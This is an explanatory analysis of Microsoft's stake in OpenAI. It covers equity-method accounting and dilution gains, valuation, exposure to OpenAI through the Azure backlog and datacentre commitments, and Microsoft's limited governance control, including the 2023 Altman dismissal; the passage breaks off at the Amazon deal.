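Microsoft counts payments from OpenAI as ordinary revenue. It accounts for its OpenAI shares separately, under "other income (expense)", using the equity method. Investors typically use this method when they have significant influence over a company but do not control it. Each period, the investor adds its part of the company's profit to its own, or subtracts its part of the loss. It adjusts the recorded value of its shares by the same amount and ignores their market price.

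In the simplest case, if a company loses $40 million, an investor that owns 25% of it records a $10 million loss. The investor pays out no cash. The loss is its share of the fall in the company's net assets, which are what the company owns minus what it owes, as valued in its accounts.

Microsoft calculates its share of OpenAI's profit or loss using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. It can't take 25% of the total, because its rights if OpenAI closed would differ from its percentage of the shares. At the end of each period, Microsoft works out how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets to its owners at the values in OpenAI's accounts. It records a gain if that amount has risen since the previous period and a loss if it has fallen.

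In a hypothetical case, an investor pays $100 million for 25% of an AI lab whose founders have put in $20 million. Under the contract, if the lab closes, the investor gets its $100 million back before the founders get anything. The lab loses $40 million in each of its first two years. Then a new investor pays $400 million for 20% of the lab, and all the owners agree to split the proceeds of any future liquidation in proportion to their shares. The first investor's holding falls from 25% to 20%.

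| Event | Lab's net assets | First investor would receive | First investor books |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investor buys in | $120 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| Lab loses $40 million | $80 million | $80 million | Loss of $20 million |
| Lab loses another $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | Loss of $40 million |
| New investor pays $400 million | $440 million | $88 million | Gain of $48 million |

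The investor owns a quarter of the shares, but it bears half of the lab's loss in the first year because the founders' $20 million absorbs the other half. In the second year, it bears the whole loss.

The funding round then gives the first investor what accountants call a dilution gain, although it has sold nothing and now owns less of the lab. The new investor paid $400 million, but its claim on the net assets is only $88 million, because it was paying mostly for hoped-for future profits. The rest of its cash raised the other owners' claims.

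The size of the gain depends on the terms of the new investment. If the new investor had insisted on getting its $400 million back first, the first investor would still have a claim of $40 million and would record no gain.

A stake's value in the accounts can also be far from its market value. In the example, the new investor's price values the whole lab at $2 billion, so the first investor's 20% is worth $400 million at that price, but the first investor records it at $88 million.

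### What Microsoft has booked on the shares

Microsoft's results from its investments in OpenAI, before tax, were as follows:

| Year to June | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Loss of $1.5 billion |
| 2025 | Loss of $4.8 billion |
| 2026 | Gain of $6.5 billion |
| Three years together | Gain of $0.2 billion |

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the three months to September 2025. Microsoft (2025) reported net income of $27.7 billion, or $30.8 billion without the investment. Windows Central, following The Register, inferred that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion that quarter, which equals roughly $3.1 billion divided by Microsoft's 27% stake.

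Dividing Microsoft's $3.1 billion loss by its percentage of the shares isn't a reliable way to estimate OpenAI's loss. Under the liquidation method, an investor's part of a loss can be well above or below its percentage of the shares, as in the example. The $3.1 billion is also an after-tax figure, so Microsoft's loss before tax was larger. OpenAI clearly lost many billions of dollars that quarter, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as $11.5 billion.

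In the next quarter, the three months to December 2025, the investment instead added about $7.6 billion to Microsoft's after-tax profit, although OpenAI was still losing money. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion, against $30.9 billion without OpenAI. OpenAI had completed its recapitalisation in October, replacing Microsoft's capped claim on profits with ordinary ownership. Microsoft attributes the year's gain mainly to dilution from the recapitalisation.

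Microsoft received no cash from the dilution gain, and most of the tax on it was deferred. In its report for the March quarter, Microsoft (2026) listed a deferred tax expense on the gain, which is tax it records now but expects to pay in a later year.

The swing from a loss to a gain on OpenAI inflated Microsoft's profit growth. Net income rose 31% in fiscal 2026, but only 22% without the OpenAI investment. The swing accounted for $8.6 billion of the $31.9 billion increase, or more than a quarter. Microsoft publishes the adjusted figure for this reason, and it better reflects how the business is doing.

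However, the adjusted figure removes only the results on the shares and still includes everything Microsoft earns by selling computing to OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI spends another $100 million on Azure and its loss grows by the same amount. Microsoft books $100 million of revenue and, if its share of the loss is a simple 25%, would also book a $25 million investment loss. The adjusted profit includes the sale but leaves out the investment loss, although both are part of OpenAI's overall effect on Microsoft's profit.

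Since the recapitalisation, the investment has hardly affected Microsoft's results. Judging by the quarterly figures, its after-tax effect was close to zero in the three months to March 2026, a gain of $480 million in the June quarter and a gain of $207 million in the September quarter.

That March, OpenAI agreed to its largest funding round, which was to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*, a Chinese technology news report. Microsoft's claim would have risen by nearly $30 billion if all of the money had arrived and every owner ranked equally in a liquidation, but its actual gains were far smaller.

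Part of the explanation may be that much of the money had not arrived by June. Selling $122 billion of shares at that price should have cut Microsoft's stake from 27% to about 23%, but it still held about 25%. The new investors may also have the right to get their money back first, in which case their cash would add little to Microsoft's claim. Microsoft may record such investments up to three months late when it doesn't get the figures in time. OpenAI's continuing losses would also have offset some of the gain.

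### Twelve billion dollars in the books

Microsoft's equity-method investments, which include OpenAI and other companies, had a combined book value of $12.0 billion in June 2026, up from $6.0 billion a year earlier. The OpenAI stake therefore had a book value of no more than $12.0 billion, roughly what Microsoft had paid for it. OpenAI had valued the stake at about $135 billion in October 2025.

Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. The book value estimates what Microsoft would get if OpenAI stopped operating and distributed the assets on its balance sheet. It leaves out most of what makes OpenAI valuable, including its researchers, its users and most of the value of its models. The $135 billion reflects OpenAI's prospects, based on what recent investors had agreed to pay.

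Where Microsoft lacks significant influence over an AI company, it can instead raise the recorded value of its shares when a new funding round sets a higher price. That is presumably why a much smaller holding in Anthropic gave it a $3.2 billion gain in one quarter, while the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion to $852 billion had little effect on its accounts. Someone who compared only these gains could badly misjudge the relative value of the two stakes.

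### What the shares are worth at recent prices

OpenAI's value has kept rising since the recapitalisation. By early November it had reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

The table below uses Microsoft's 27% stake for October 2025 and about 25%, the latest percentage Microsoft has published, for later dates. The multiple is the stake's value divided by the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had paid in by June 2026.

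| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Microsoft's stake | Multiple of $11.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $135 billion | 11 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $213 billion | 18 |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $313 billion | 26 |

Microsoft's current stake in OpenAI is probably a little below 25%. The $11 billion raised in November would reduce it only to about 24.8%. If the rest of the March shares also came after June, the stake could be nearer 23%. It would then be worth about $290 billion, and the multiple would be 24.

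This is an extraordinary return for a large corporate investment. If Microsoft had paid the whole $11.9 billion in July 2019, a rise to $313 billion by now would be a return of about 56% a year. It paid most of the money in 2023 or later, so the true annual rate is higher.

Microsoft's stake alone is now worth, on paper, three times the old combined profit cap for all the earliest investors, so Microsoft could not have made this much under its original contract. Hood reasonably expected at the time that Azure would earn more than the capped shares, but since October 2025 the shares have been worth far more than everything OpenAI has paid Microsoft.

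### Could Microsoft get that price?

Microsoft probably couldn't sell its whole stake at the price implied by OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, at least not soon. In November, investors paid $11 billion for new shares worth less than 1% of the company, and the valuation applies that price to all the other shares. At that price, Microsoft's stake is worth about 28 times what those investors put in.

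OpenAI has had trouble finding even that much money. In September it planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but it is now seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had expected. The difference between the two valuations is worth about $37 billion to Microsoft on paper, or three times its total investment in OpenAI.

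The new shares may also be worth more than Microsoft's, because investors in late funding rounds often get protections that earlier shareholders lack, such as the right to be repaid first if the company fails. Valuing OpenAI by multiplying the newest share price by the total number of shares ignores these differences. Microsoft has not published the liquidation rights of its OpenAI shares.

Microsoft would owe substantial tax on any sale of its stake. Its $6.5 billion gain in fiscal 2026 came to $5.0 billion after tax. At the same rate, tax on a $300 billion gain would be about $70 billion.

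Microsoft seems to have kept almost all of its shares. It attributes the fall in its percentage stake to the recapitalisation and OpenAI's new funding, and it mentions no sale of OpenAI shares. It may have good reasons to wait, since a sale by OpenAI's closest partner would worry other investors and reduce Microsoft's influence.

### OpenAI's plans to list

A stock market listing would give Microsoft a more reliable price for its stake and an easier way to sell it. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion and could have listed as early as September, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026). At $1 trillion, Microsoft's one-quarter stake would be worth $250 billion, or 21 times its investment.

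By mid-September OpenAI was instead considering a private funding round and a listing in 2027. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of that year. There is no listing price yet, so the latest valuation is the $1.25 trillion from the private round.

If OpenAI went public, Microsoft's accounts would not necessarily show the stake at market value. If Microsoft kept a large stake and significant influence, it would probably continue to use the equity method, and the stake's book value would still follow OpenAI's net assets. But outsiders could calculate the stake's market value from the daily share price. They could also read OpenAI's audited accounts, which might show more about what it pays Microsoft and for what.

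Until then, Microsoft would have to find private buyers, and it would be approaching many of the same investors as OpenAI. OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of its $20 billion target by early December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

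## What does Microsoft stand to lose if OpenAI falters?

If Microsoft lost its whole $11.9 billion investment in OpenAI, the loss would be less than one month of its operating profit. Its larger exposure is to OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI has promised to buy well over $200 billion of computing, and Microsoft is building and leasing datacentres partly to supply it. If OpenAI bought less, Microsoft would still have the buildings and chips, and most of their costs, so its loss would depend largely on what other customers would pay to use them.

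### The backlog

Microsoft reports its commercial remaining performance obligation, which analysts call the backlog. This is revenue it has not yet earned from signed contracts, including both Azure contracts and multi-year Office subscriptions.

Microsoft's backlog stood at $392 billion in September 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. When an analyst asked that October how many customers it depended on, Hood, the chief financial officer, said it covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes". Three months later the backlog had grown to $625 billion, and Microsoft (2026) told analysts that about 45% of it came from OpenAI. Most of the increase came from OpenAI's October promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

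| Date | Backlog | Growth over a year | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $392 billion | 51% | – |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | 110% | About 45%, or $281 billion |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | Estimated 32% to 41% |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | 73% | – |

The June estimate comes from two growth rates that Microsoft (2026) gave on its July earnings call. The backlog grew 84% in a year including OpenAI and 25% excluding it. The total must have been about $368 billion in June 2025. If none of that had come from OpenAI, 25% growth would have brought other customers' share to $460 billion, leaving at least $218 billion, or 32% of the total, for OpenAI. The true figure is probably higher, because OpenAI already had Azure contracts in 2025. The upper estimate of 41% assumes that OpenAI still accounted for $281 billion of the backlog, as it did in December. It probably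 accounted for no more than that, since Hood said that all the growth in the June quarter came from customers other than frontier labs.

If OpenAI cancelled $100 billion of its orders, Microsoft would lose the profit on those orders, not the full $100 billion, and would save the cost of any chips it had not yet bought. Microsoft may also have allowed for some shortfall already. It reports the backlog after deducting reserves, and says in its annual report that the estimate takes account of "potential renegotiation of commitments". It doesn't publish the amount it has deducted for OpenAI.

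At its current pace, OpenAI would need nearly eight years to buy the $250 billion of services it has promised to buy from Microsoft. It paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter. If OpenAI paid the reported 20% revenue share on sales of about $10 billion, that share made up about $2 billion of the total, which leaves roughly $8 billion for computing.

### What Microsoft has spent and promised

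Microsoft has to pay for most of the equipment before it can bill anyone for using it. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as datacentres and chips) was $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Azure's revenue that quarter was $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The comparison shows how far Microsoft is building ahead of its income, though it is a little unfair because Microsoft will use the equipment for years and runs Copilot and its own research on some of it.

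Roughly two-thirds of the spending in recent quarters went on processors, whose cost Microsoft spreads over about six years. Most of the rest went on sites and buildings. In July Microsoft raised the expected life of its datacentres from 15 years to 25, which reduces their annual depreciation. The change also moves many future leases into a category that doesn't count as capital expenditure. Microsoft therefore lowered its capital expenditure forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion without planning to build any less.

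Depreciation, which was $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026, will keep rising as new sites open. As of June 2026, Microsoft had also committed to $743.8 billion of future payments. These included $443.5 billion for leases, mostly for the $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and $194.1 billion for purchases, mainly for datacentres. Microsoft does not break these sums down by customer, but it would have signed many of the leases and orders without OpenAI, so its exposure to OpenAI is much smaller than the total.

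Hood told analysts in July that if demand fell, Microsoft would slow its purchases of processors, which are its largest cost and have fairly short delivery times, and could delay construction or leave new buildings partly empty. These measures would work well if Microsoft saw the decline coming, but less well if it were sudden. Microsoft must pay $169.0 billion of its purchase commitments by June 2027 and $411.1 billion of its lease payments after that.

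Microsoft has a wide profit margin to absorb a shock. Its cloud business had a gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, of 66% in fiscal 2026, but that business includes Office subscriptions, which cost little to deliver. The segment that contains Azure had a gross margin of 58%, down from 62% the year before, because its direct costs grew by 44% while its revenue grew by 30%. The more Microsoft earns by renting out expensive chips, the more a given fall in revenue will reduce its profit.

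### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion.

Bishop reported that Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the same three months. OpenAI's bills from Microsoft were therefore about as large as its own revenue, so it had to use investors' money to cover nearly all its other costs, including its researchers and other cloud providers. Microsoft's bills made up nearly half of the roughly $20.9 billion in total costs implied by OpenAI's revenue and loss. These comparisons are approximate, since the two companies may record some costs and sales at different times.

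OpenAI does not seem close to running out of money. The $122 billion that investors agreed in March to provide would, if all of it arrives, cover nearly three years of operating losses at $10.9 billion a quarter. But the $11 billion it had raised by early December in its latest round would cover only one more quarter. These are rough estimates, because the cash OpenAI spends could be higher or lower than its operating loss.

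OpenAI could solve the problem by growing. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November, already above the third-quarter rate. But sales had barely changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing". Two flat months don't establish a trend, especially after a year in which sales nearly tripled. If sales stayed flat for much longer, OpenAI would have trouble justifying larger purchases from Microsoft, and investors would have less reason to pay for them.

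OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, as Prior (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That equals an average quarter's bills for fiscal 2026. Large business customers often take a few months to pay, so the amount is not in itself a sign of trouble. But if OpenAI became insolvent, Microsoft would have to claim the money alongside other creditors, having already paid for the electricity and chips.

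### The January 2026 share-price fall

Microsoft gave the 45% figure on 28 January 2026, when it announced its results for the December quarter. Its shares fell, and GeekWire later put the loss of market value at $357 billion. That was about a tenth of the value of outside shareholders' stock at the end of December ($3.6 trillion), and more than twice OpenAI's October valuation of Microsoft's stake ($135 billion).

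The results themselves were good. Revenue rose 17%, and earnings per share rose 24% without the gain on the OpenAI stake. Analysts on that evening's call gave several reasons for the fall:

- Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said that capital expenditure was growing faster than investors had expected and Azure perhaps a little more slowly. They doubted that the spending would earn a good return.
- Mark Moerdler of Bernstein pointed out that Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over six years, while its backlog had an average duration of only two and a half. He asked how it could be sure of enough revenue in the later years.
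- Brent Thill of Jefferies asked about the durability of OpenAI's part of the backlog and added, "I think everyone's concerned about the exposure".

Hood answered Thill by pointing to the other 55%, roughly $350 billion from a wide range of customers, which had grown 28% in a year. She called OpenAI "a great partnership" but did not discuss whether it could pay.

She replied to Moerdler that short Office contracts pull the average duration down. Customers had already signed contracts for many of the new AI chips that covered most of the chips' useful lives, and some of the largest customers had contracts that covered the whole of it. In her view, this removed much of the risk he had described. The contracts do remove the risk that Microsoft will buy chips and find no customer for them, but Microsoft then depends on the customer to keep paying for six years. OpenAI, the largest such customer,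 loses money, so its contract is a weaker guarantee than the same contract with a profitable company would be.

Nobody can say how much of the $357 billion was due to OpenAI, because investors learned about the spending, Azure's growth and the concentration of the backlog on the same evening. The reaction to the September 2026 results, when Microsoft was receiving more from OpenAI than ever, suggests that growth mattered a great deal. Microsoft's shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading on 28 October, after it reported 48% growth for Azure and capital expenditure below analysts' forecasts.

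### If OpenAI halved its payments

If OpenAI halved its payments to Microsoft from the level of the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft would lose $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year. That is about 5% of Microsoft's annualized revenue of $369 billion.

The effect on profit could be twice as large in percentage terms. Most of a datacentre's cost is fixed once Microsoft has built and equipped it. If the freed machines stood idle, Microsoft would save some electricity but still bear the depreciation and lease payments. Nearly all of the lost $20 billion would then come out of operating profit, which was running at $184 billion a year. Profit would therefore fall by up to 11%.

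Microsoft could reduce the loss by renting the machines to others, but that would not replace the revenue share, which depends on OpenAI's sales. The table below assumes that $4 billion of the lost $20 billion is revenue share and $16 billion is computing. It ignores any savings on electricity, so its figures for lost profit are upper limits.

| What happens to the freed computing | Revenue lost each year | Part of total revenue | Part of operating profit |
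|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rents it | $20.0 billion | 5% | 11% |
| Others rent half at the same price | $12.0 billion | 3% | 7% |
| Others rent all of it at a 20% discount | $7.2 billion | 2% | 4% |
| Others rent 90% at the same price | $5.6 billion | 2% | 3% |

Microsoft would remain very profitable even in the worst of these outcomes. If OpenAI stopped paying and nobody else rented the machines, Microsoft would lose $40 billion a year, or about 22% of its operating profit. It might also have to write off up to $12 billion for its shares and about $6 billion of unpaid bills. Before those one-off losses, it would still earn more than $140 billion a year.

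Shareholders could lose far more than these sums, because they value Microsoft partly for Azure's growth. If OpenAI had bought $4 billion less computing in the September quarter and no other customer had bought it instead, Azure would have grown by about 30% rather than 48%. Investors had been unhappy in January with growth of 39%. If OpenAI faltered, they would also have to reconsider Microsoft's future sales and the value of its OpenAI shares, worth roughly $300 billion on paper, at the same time.

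The current figures show what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI faltered now. Microsoft could lose more if OpenAI kept its promise for a few years and then faltered, because Microsoft would by then have bought many more chips for OpenAI and could avoid fewer of the leases. Half of OpenAI's payments might also have grown from $20 billion a year to $40 billion.

### Would others rent the machines?

If OpenAI used less of Microsoft's cloud capacity, other customers would probably buy it at present. Foley (2025) reported in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* that in October 2025 Microsoft's executives expected its shortage of cloud capacity to last until at least June 2026. In July 2026 Hood said that demand still exceeded supply, "in a relatively extreme moment", and pointed to the prices people were paying for computing at short notice. When Microsoft's engineers freed some capacity by using existing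 machines more efficiently, customers quickly bought it.

Anthropic, OpenAI's most direct competitor, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, Herrera reported. That minimum averages about $7 billion a year, compared with the $16 billion a year in computing sales that Microsoft would have to replace if OpenAI halved its purchases. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion in total to its suppliers, so it could presumably take more of Microsoft's capacity if it needed more computing sooner.

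Microsoft could also use some of the machines OpenAI gave up itself, either to speed up Copilot or to train its own models. In January Hood said Microsoft gave new chips first to its Copilot products and then to its own researchers, and Azure customers got what remained. Chips used this way would bring in no rent, but they could save Microsoft from buying others.

All this evidence comes from a period when computing was scarce, and why OpenAI faltered would matter as much as how badly. If OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing to serve them, and Microsoft could rent the chips out again fairly easily. But if OpenAI faltered because businesses were finding AI less useful than they had hoped, other labs would cut back too. If Microsoft then rented the chips to Anthropic, it would still depend on a risky customer. As Fortune observed when Anthropic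 published its prospectus in October, Anthropic has fixed commitments to its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time.

A fall in rental prices could hurt Microsoft even if all its servers stayed in use. Suppose Microsoft buys $6 billion of servers and spreads the cost over six years, so depreciation is $1 billion a year. Electricity and other running costs are $0.4 billion a year, and the customer pays $2 billion a year, leaving a profit of $0.6 billion. After two years the customer leaves, and the only replacement pays 40% less, or $1.2 billion a year. A 30% cut would have eliminated the profit, so Microsoft now loses $0.2 billion a year. It should still accept the new customer, since $1.2 billion more than covers the running costs, but it won't recover all of the $4 billion in server costs that remained to be depreciated when the first customer left.

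Losing a customer early would be especially costly because, according to Hood, Microsoft runs a set of chips more efficiently as they age. If a customer has agreed to a price for the chips' whole life, Microsoft's margin rises in the later years. A replacement customer would probably not pay that price for old chips when newer ones were available.

Some of the newest sites may also suit only a few tenants. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater datacentres in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that they can train very large models together, and few companies train models of that size. Microsoft could divide such a site among many customers who only run models, but those customers might not pay extra for the costly connections between the chips.

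### Is Microsoft paying for its own sales?

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics of the AI boom worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is.

Suppose a cloud provider with sales of $100 billion invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on the provider's computing. The provider's sales rise by 10%, although the extra money came from the provider itself. Its shareholders may value the company more highly because of this growth. New investors in the lab may see its larger computing budget as a sign of progress and pay more for its shares, which raises the value of the provider's stake. If the lab later fails, the provider loses both its sales to the lab and its investment.

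Nearly all the money that OpenAI now spends with Microsoft comes from OpenAI's customers and other investors, so Microsoft is no longer simply getting its own investment back as revenue.

OpenAI's bills from Microsoft are about equal to its sales, so it needs new investment to cover them and its other costs. Investors provide that money partly because they expect OpenAI to grow, and Microsoft builds datacentres partly because OpenAI has promised to buy from it. Investors and Microsoft can therefore each cite the other's spending to justify their own. Microsoft also owns shares in Anthropic, the most obvious alternative customer for its datacentres.

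Microsoft argues that customers want more computing than it can supply and that it can put the same datacentres to other uses. Hood has described the infrastructure as "pretty fungible", meaning that Azure can run whichever models customers prefer. This is a good reply to the claim that the machines would immediately sit idle, but a weaker one to the broader criticism, because some of the excess demand comes from labs that also depend on investors.

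Microsoft would have a large and growing cloud business even if investors stopped funding AI labs. The company said in July that nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than frontier labs, and that its backlog excluding OpenAI had grown by 25%. These customers mostly pay from their own income rather than from investors' money.

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is increasing. OpenAI's $10 billion equalled about 16% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the September 2026 quarter, compared with 11% in fiscal 2026. OpenAI also accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue, as Corden reported, so although the rest of the cloud business protects Microsoft from ruin, it isn't evidence that the spending on AI datacentres will pay off.

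On the July call, Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too many datacentres. Nadella replied that everyone was reading about 1873, when an American railway boom ended in a financial panic. He said that Microsoft needed a broad mix of customers and had to "run an efficient railroad". He expected ups and downs but no reversal of the long-term growth in AI.

### Leaving part of the demand to Oracle

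Microsoft could have been even more exposed if it had supplied all the computing that OpenAI wanted. In 2024 and 2025 it let Oracle and other companies supply part of it. During 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and then its right of first refusal.

Nadella defended this approach on the October 2025 earnings call. He said Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run. He added that each time Microsoft turned down some business, "the day after, I feel better", CRN Asia reported. In January he told analysts that Microsoft did not want to maximise just one of its businesses while computing was scarce. A chip rented to OpenAI was unavailable for Copilot, whose customers might stay for many years and buy other products.

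Microsoft limited its commitments to OpenAI partly because it lacked the capacity to serve even its existing customers. But it could have promised OpenAI more and made other customers wait. Signing another $100 billion of OpenAI contracts by December 2025 would have raised OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog from 45% to about 53%, and Microsoft would have needed still more leases to fulfil them.

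The decision cost Microsoft some sales and gave OpenAI experience of working with its rivals, but Oracle and the others took on the risk of building for a customer that loses money. This looks like a sensible trade for Microsoft, which already had a large stake in OpenAI's success through its shares and the revenue share, and would have increased that exposure by renting it more machines.

However, Microsoft still faces risk from the computing capacity it left other suppliers to provide. OpenAI has to pay all its suppliers from the same limited cash, so its commitments to Oracle make it harder to meet its commitments to Microsoft. If OpenAI cut its purchases everywhere, Microsoft would have to compete with those suppliers to find new customers for spare capacity, and prices would probably fall.

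## How much control does a minority stake give?

Microsoft has had a great deal of influence over OpenAI but has never controlled it. It could not stop OpenAI's board from firing Sam Altman in 2023. Most of its influence came from supplying OpenAI with computing power and licensing OpenAI's technology, rather than from voting its shares. That influence has shrunk as OpenAI has found other investors and cloud providers.

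### The votes that came with the money

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, but Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not give it that power. Until October 2025, Microsoft's stake was in the for-profit arm, which the nonprofit ran through a wholly owned management company. Microsoft was not a member of the nonprofit.

*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, gives the fullest account of Microsoft's rights. CMA officials read internal documents from both companies, but removed many details from the published decision to protect business secrets. They found that Microsoft's votes covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. These typically let an investor block changes that would damage its own financial claim, but not choose the company's products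 or chief executive. A larger stake would probably have made little difference, because the nonprofit would still have been in charge.

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. FTC staff noted that Microsoft also had an informal link through Reid Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, and Microsoft had no representative on it when the crisis came that November.

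### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman as directors. The board had not consulted Microsoft, which learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. The CMA found that the decision had nothing to do with Microsoft.

Nadella later testified that it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" and that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors, Courthouse News reported. He feared that OpenAI's employees would leave in large numbers, and that Altman and Brockman would start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft had a plan to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar.

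On the evening of 19 November, Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI research lab inside the company. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's employees signed a petition threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. On the morning of 21 November, Kevin Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. That evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

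The job offers worked because OpenAI's value depended on its staff. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but it would have had little left to govern if nearly everyone had gone. The employees' threat to quit was more convincing because Microsoft could hire them together and give them enough chips to continue their work. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the researchers might not have had to start from nothing. Nadella told an interviewer that week, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data", in remarks that FTC staff quoted. He was optimistic about the people, most of whom still worked for OpenAI.

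Microsoft's offer also protected it if the board refused to give way. Its shares in OpenAI might then have become nearly worthless, but it would have hired much of a frontier lab's staff. It would also have had to pay their salaries and the cost of training models, expenses it had tried to avoid by investing in OpenAI.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board and heard about the proposed new directors through Altman. Its views on them were not decisive.

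Microsoft would find this kind of leverage hard to use again, because it depended on OpenAI's staff wanting what Microsoft wanted. If the staff had sided with the board, Microsoft's job offer would have achieved nothing. Staff are also unlikely to threaten to resign over the price of computing or the terms of Microsoft's licence.

### The observer seat

On 20 November, while Altman was still out as OpenAI's CEO, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and that the company's governance would have to change. He left open whether Microsoft would ask for its own directors (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

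In December 2023 OpenAI let Microsoft appoint an observer to the nonprofit's board, who could attend meetings but not vote. An observer could have given Microsoft more warning of another dismissal like Sam Altman's, but could not have prevented it.

Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, when competition authorities in several countries were examining the partnership. According to a Reuters report cited by FTC staff, it did so to stave off antitrust scrutiny. Microsoft evidently judged that the seat was worth less than the trouble it caused with regulators. A company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI through regular stakeholder meetings. By January 2025, OpenAI's board had grown from four members to ten, all independent of management except Altman.

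### Influence over OpenAI's other deals

Microsoft had more effect on OpenAI's everyday business. Its licence and its position as OpenAI's only supplier of computing gave it a say in which companies OpenAI could work with, and the CMA described several cases of this from 2023.

- OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product using OpenAI's API instead.
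- Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with this, and the two companies later made a deal.
- OpenAI had trouble working with some businesses that used other clouds, because of how Microsoft used its position as supplier.

In the first case, Microsoft may have kept OpenAI from helping a competitor, although the published text does not prove that Microsoft's objection was the reason. The competitor still got OpenAI's models, so at most Microsoft prevented close cooperation between the two.

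OpenAI also did things that Microsoft probably disliked. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which was aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The following year it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. Microsoft gave the CMA these examples to show that OpenAI was independent, so it had reason to choose them carefully, but both products were real and public.

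### Consent to the restructuring

OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation most when it wanted to become a public benefit corporation. It announced the plan in December 2024, hoping to raise money on more conventional terms. OpenAI had already complained to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence.

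The CMA redacted the name of that right from its decision but classed it as an investor protection. It was most likely a power to withhold consent. Although such a power is formally defensive, the investor can ask for something in return for agreeing, and it can ask for more when the company needs the change urgently. The CMA considered Microsoft's possible use of the right consistent with a high degree of influence.

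In October 2025, both companies got what they most wanted. OpenAI got its new structure, and Microsoft got an uncapped stake, a longer licence and a very large Azure order. Microsoft could delay the restructuring by withholding its consent, but it could not design the new structure alone. Once OpenAI had completed the restructuring, Microsoft could no longer use that consent to bargain.

### The Amazon dispute

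In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. As part of the deal, Amazon's cloud became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that nothing in their relationship had changed.

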